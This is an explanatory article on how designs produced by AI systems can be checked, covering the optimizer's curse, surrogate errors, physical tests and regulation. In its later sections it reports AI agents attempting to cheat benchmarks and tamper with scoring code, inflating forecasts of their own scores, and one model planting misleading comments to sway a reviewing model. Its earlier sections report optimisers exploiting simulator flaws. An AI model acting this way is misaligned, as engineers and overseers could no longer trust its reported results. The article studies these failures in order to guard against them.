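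The measurements have to be right as well. An automated laboratory called A-Lab reported making 43 new materials, but another team concluded that none was new. Most had been misidentified, and the rest were already known. If engineers had added those results to a database, the validated domain would have seemed larger than it was, and a model trained on the database would have learned the mistakes.

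Even accurate automated tests mostly measure samples and small parts. They could give an aircraft maker far better data on a composite material and how much its strength varies. But they would not replace a full-size test like the one that exposed the weak join in the 787.

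## How can a design produced by AI be checked?

Engineers can check a design from an AI system in the same ways as any other, but a good simulation result is weaker evidence that the AI's design will work. An AI system may try thousands of designs, and the simulation often overestimates the performance of the one that scores best. That design may also be unlike anything engineers have tested, so the simulation's past successes are little reason to trust its result. The most reliable checks are therefore measurements that the AI system could neither see nor choose.

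### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose an AI system designs 1,000 shelf brackets that must each hold 100 kilograms, and every one would actually fail at 95. The simulation is right on average, but its result for each bracket is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. About two thirds of the brackets therefore score between 85 and 105. The largest overestimate among 1,000 brackets averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the top-scoring bracket scores about 127 kilograms. It appears to have a comfortable margin but would break under the required load.

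James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, as quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, the best of three equally good options looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The exaggeration grows to about 1.5 standard deviations for ten options and 4.9 for a million, so generating more candidates makes the problem worse, though slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in *The Optimizer's Curse* because of an error in their simulation.

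Searching is still worthwhile when the designs really differ. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of τ and the simulation's errors have one of σ, the part of the winner's apparent advantage that is real averages

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the designs' true values and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs scores about 46 kilograms above the average design but is only about 23 kilograms better. An engineer who knows σ, the standard deviation of the errors, can correct the score. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes two papers that use Bayesian methods for such corrections. But σ has to describe the errors for designs like the winner, which perhaps nobody has measured.

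A new measurement avoids the problem. If an engineer builds the winning bracket and loads it, any error in that measurement did not influence the choice of bracket. This advantage disappears if the company builds twenty of the best brackets and reports only the best test result.

The errors in real simulations are also more harmful than this example assumes. Simulations tend to score particular kinds of design too highly, and an optimiser that keeps adjusting a design to raise its score can move steadily towards those kinds.

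### Optimisers that found the flaws

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from more than twenty years of programs finding unintended solutions. In 2002, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would oscillate steadily. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. In 2018, a program learned to play the game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. In 2020, programs playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator surfed on boxes and pushed ramps through walls.

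Language models have since done the same with engineering simulations. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used one to arrange solar panels in three dimensions so that they would collect as much energy as possible in a day. The first winning designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. Once the researchers required every panel to connect to the ground, the search produced stacks of tiny slivers that the simulator failed to register as solid, so light passed through them. After the researchers fixed this flaw, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than an open cube with the same panel area that people had designed in 2012.

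An optimiser can easily exploit a surrogate, because the surrogate's errors can be very large for unfamiliar shapes. Affinita, Xu and colleagues used a surrogate to design a glider's wing for short landings in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026). Without restrictions, the optimiser found a wing that scored 17% better, but its upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, the slower program whose results had trained the surrogate, failed to produce an answer at 92% of the flight conditions they checked. When they restricted the optimiser to designs with high surrogate confidence, the median error fell to 3.5%. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) also found the smallest surrogate errors when the optimiser stayed close to realistic car shapes.

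An optimiser can also improve its target while making something else worse. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran Tosca, a commercial optimiser, on a stent (a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open). Tosca cut peak stress by 39% on the surfaces it could move, but strain built up in neighbouring areas outside its target. In one spot, the strain reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the material data. They add that an expert might well have got a better result by setting Tosca up differently.

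A surrogate can remain accurate for the designs that a search selects. In one wing-section task in *ShapeBench* (2026), the surrogate agreed with XFoil to within 0.5% for the designs from the four best methods. Using a standard solver during the search also helps. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) describes a combination of surrogate and solver that finished 6.7 times as fast as a search with CFD alone and found designs that were at least as good. A CFD check after the search can reject a bad design, but it can't supply a good one that the search never considered. When that paper's surrogate worked alone, such a check recovered acceptable designs from only four of six searches.

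### New designs and old evidence

Even a search that doesn't exploit a model's errors can end at a design outside the range where the model was validated. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) compared two surrogates on 37 vehicle shapes, four of which lay outside the range of the others. One surrogate's average error was 1.3 to 2.2 times as large for those four as for the rest. The other surrogate was more accurate than the first for every quantity within the range, but less accurate, sometimes only slightly, for every quantity outside it. A company that chose the surrogate with the smaller error on familiar shapes would have picked the worse one for new shapes.

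AI agents have the same difficulty with their own work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or sizing the structure of concrete buildings. The agents could develop their work using example cases, and the benchmark then scored it on hidden ones. Scores, out of 100, averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, and 13 points lower in physical engineering. The gap was about 11 points where the examples and hidden cases came from the same source and 24 where they were deliberately different.

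The AI model Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly from drawings but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. Cole and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so the gap between example and hidden parts may be smaller in ordinary engineering work.

Engineers can restrict an AI system to designs within the validated domain, as process design kits restrict chip designs. This makes the system's designs easier to trust, but it also rules out unfamiliar designs, which might have been its main advantage. Engineers have to run new tests for designs outside that domain, as the FAA already expects for new kinds of structure.

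### Hardware that people built and tested

The best-known early success is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006. A NASA team used an evolutionary algorithm to design irregular bent-wire shapes and scored each one with an electromagnetic simulation. The team then built the best designs and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio waves. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved and built a new version in about a month, and the antennas worked in space. The approach suited this problem because physicists know the equations for radio waves around a wire very well, and a wire prototype costs little.

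The evidence on computer-designed rocket engines comes mostly from companies. LEAP 71, based in Dubai, generates engines with a program called Noyron. The company calls the program AI, though it seems to rely more on written engineering rules than on learning from data. In June 2024, LEAP 71 fired a 3D-printed engine in Britain. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), from the test site's owner, AEL, confirms a long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust. According to prog.world's *Commercial Company Tests 3D Printed Liquid Fuel Rocket Engine Designed by AI*, which appears to repeat the company's account, the engine survived intact, but its cooling channels lost more pressure than the model had predicted because the printed surfaces were rough.

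LEAP 71 later took two 20-kilonewton methane engines from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. Davies reports in TCT Magazine that the one with a conventional nozzle ran steadily. The other, a less common type called an aerospike, fired once after trouble starting. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use a 200-kilonewton aerospike from LEAP 71, announced in March 2026 that the engine was built and would be fired later in the year. These tests show that the program can quickly produce engines that run, but a handful of burns gives very little evidence of how often an engine would fail.

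A working chip doesn't prove that the AI that arranged it did better than other methods would have. In 2021 Google described a program that learns by trial and error to arrange the large blocks on a chip, and it has since used the program for several generations of its own AI processors. The processors work, so the layouts are at least sound. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported in 2023 that established methods often did as well as Google's program or better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an important training step and used too little computing power. Manufacturing the same chip with both kinds of layout would give much better evidence of which method is better, but Google has not published such a comparison.

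A physical test can also succeed and still reveal that the designers asked for the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which an AI controller held the hot gas steady in a real fusion machine in Switzerland. The machine's physicists had doubted that this was possible. But the controller had used magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine, and the physicists asked the team training the controller not to do it again. The team then retrained the controller without those coils.

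### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulation, built independently | Set-up mistakes and exploits of one program's flaws | Physics that both simulations leave out |
| Predictions recorded before the test | Adjustments made after the result is known | Errors in conditions nobody tests |
| Physical spot checks chosen by an outsider | Designs or models tuned to a known test | Rare failures and slow ones, such as fatigue |
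| Larger margins | Moderate errors from almost any cause | Kinds of failure nobody considered |
| Staged use | Early faults, while few people are at risk | Rare or late faults |
| Monitoring in service | Slow damage and unexpected conditions | Sudden failures |

A design can be checked by running it through a second simulation, as was done with the stent. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the design, and one of its redesigns had 25% less strain than the original in the simulation it worked with. A colleague of Starostina's team then ran both designs through a more detailed model that the AI had never seen, and the redesign had only 14% less strain. This model also included a step that the first left out, in which doctors' equipment squeezes the stent to a small diameter. The redesign needed about 16% more force to squeeze. Starostina and colleagues report no physical test, so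 an error common to both models could remain.

A large enough set of recorded predictions can show that a model is overconfident. Cole and colleagues asked each model to forecast its scores on the hidden cases and to give a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. The ranges contained the true score in 55% of runs, and the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. On the stent, 12 of GPT-6 Astra's 14 predictions were too optimistic, though the later ones missed by very little.

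Spot checks work best when the designer can't predict them, which is why Euro NCAP picks some of its sled tests at random. If a design fails in 10% of its intended conditions, ten random tests have a 65% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails in 1% of them, the chance falls to about 10%. An outsider can also withhold a measurement from the designer. *OPERA* (2026) does this with AI agents that run optical experiments, and uses the withheld measurement to count how often an agent's score rises without any physical improvement.

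Margins should reflect how many designs the AI tried. If an engineer had drawn only one bracket and it scored 20 kilograms above the requirement, an error with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms would seldom be large enough to make it unsafe. But the winner of the 1,000 brackets scored 27 kilograms above the requirement and was still too weak. A reviewer who sees only the winning design and its score can't tell these cases apart, so the company should also disclose how many designs the AI tried.

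Staged use and monitoring can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but they take time. If 100 units all survive a year, the 3/n rule shows only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3%. A fault in the design would also be present in every unit already sold.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI can do part of the checking. In the solar panel study, a coding agent helped a human expert identify the floating panels and the slivers, and proposed changes to the scoring. AI can also help choose between designs. When Cole and colleagues picked whichever of eight attempts scored best on the example cases, they got 71% of the possible improvement in physical engineering.

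Agents are much worse at judging whether their best design is good enough. In Cole and colleagues' study, agents estimated their own scores in 89% of runs, and the estimates were 25 points too high on average. In about half the runs, agents mentioned a risk that the work would fail on new cases, but their estimates in those runs were just as inflated. In a separate experiment, telling agents to check every change made them more likely to keep their original design, but they were still checking against the same examples, and their scores did not rise.

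Weaker language models may not notice that a simulation measures the wrong thing. When Starostina and colleagues had six models set up a simulation simpler than the one for the stent, the weakest reported success with set-ups that ran but measured something else. A person therefore wrote the set-up for the stent simulation.

A second AI model can usefully check a design only if the first can't mislead it. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another identified the skills they required. The first began adding comments that listed skills its puzzles didn't need, and the second included those skills in its answers. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model. An AI reviewer of an aircraft part should likewise work from the geometry and raw results, without the designing model's explanation.

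Some agents also cheat. Cole and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 1.3% of all their runs, and in 5.3% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the highest rate. These rates depend on the tasks and on how researchers detect cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts actions that break a test's rules or go beyond its permitted scope, and treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm each case it reported but may also have missed some. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

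Even a low rate of attempted cheating matters if a company keeps only the best result. At 1.3%, about 13 of 1,000 runs would include an attempt, and if one succeeds and scores better than honest work, the company will pick it. Cole and colleagues guarded against this by scoring the finished work on a separate system, with a clean copy of the checking code. Some agents tried to tamper with the scoring, but none raised its score that way.

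In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of an AI's proof follows from the axioms, so it doesn't matter how many attempts failed or whether the AI tried to cheat. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

Engineers can prove some things about hardware too, for example that a circuit multiplies every pair of numbers correctly. They could prove that the bracket's droop, as calculated by the formula, stays below a limit for every arm between 15 and 30 centimetres long. But such a proof starts from equations and requirements that people wrote down. It can't establish that the plaster will hold the screws, or that the buyer will never hang more than 100 kilograms on the bracket. The Swiss fusion controller did what its designers had asked, and the fault came from requirements they had left out.

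### What regulators require

The FAA, EASA and the FDA mostly judge the evidence for a product, regardless of whether a person or an AI system designed it. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, aircraft certification still rests on physical testing, both for minor modifications and for completely new designs. A manufacturer can use an AI system to design a wing, but the wing is subject to the same rule on proof of structure as any other.

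The FAA issued a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in July 2024, and EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Both documents mainly concern AI that operates in aircraft or air traffic systems, such as software that recognises a runway. Neither sets out a general procedure for accepting a neural network's prediction in place of a structural or flight test.

The FDA distinguishes more explicitly between finding a product and proving that it works. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI models used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft leaves out drug discovery, so it doesn't limit which AI a company uses to find a molecule. For the models it covers, a company would have to define the question the model is used to answer, assess the risk of relying on it, and plan and document tests of its credibility. One of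 the FDA's examples is a model that predicts which patients can safely go home after a dose, where a wrong prediction could be fatal.

The FDA's procedure for simulations of medical devices does not cover pure machine learning, but companies can still use AI in the design work. A company can use a neural surrogate to choose an implant's shape, then submit conventional simulations and laboratory tests as evidence for that shape. To submit the surrogate's own prediction as evidence, the company has to agree separately with the FDA on how to show that the prediction is credible.
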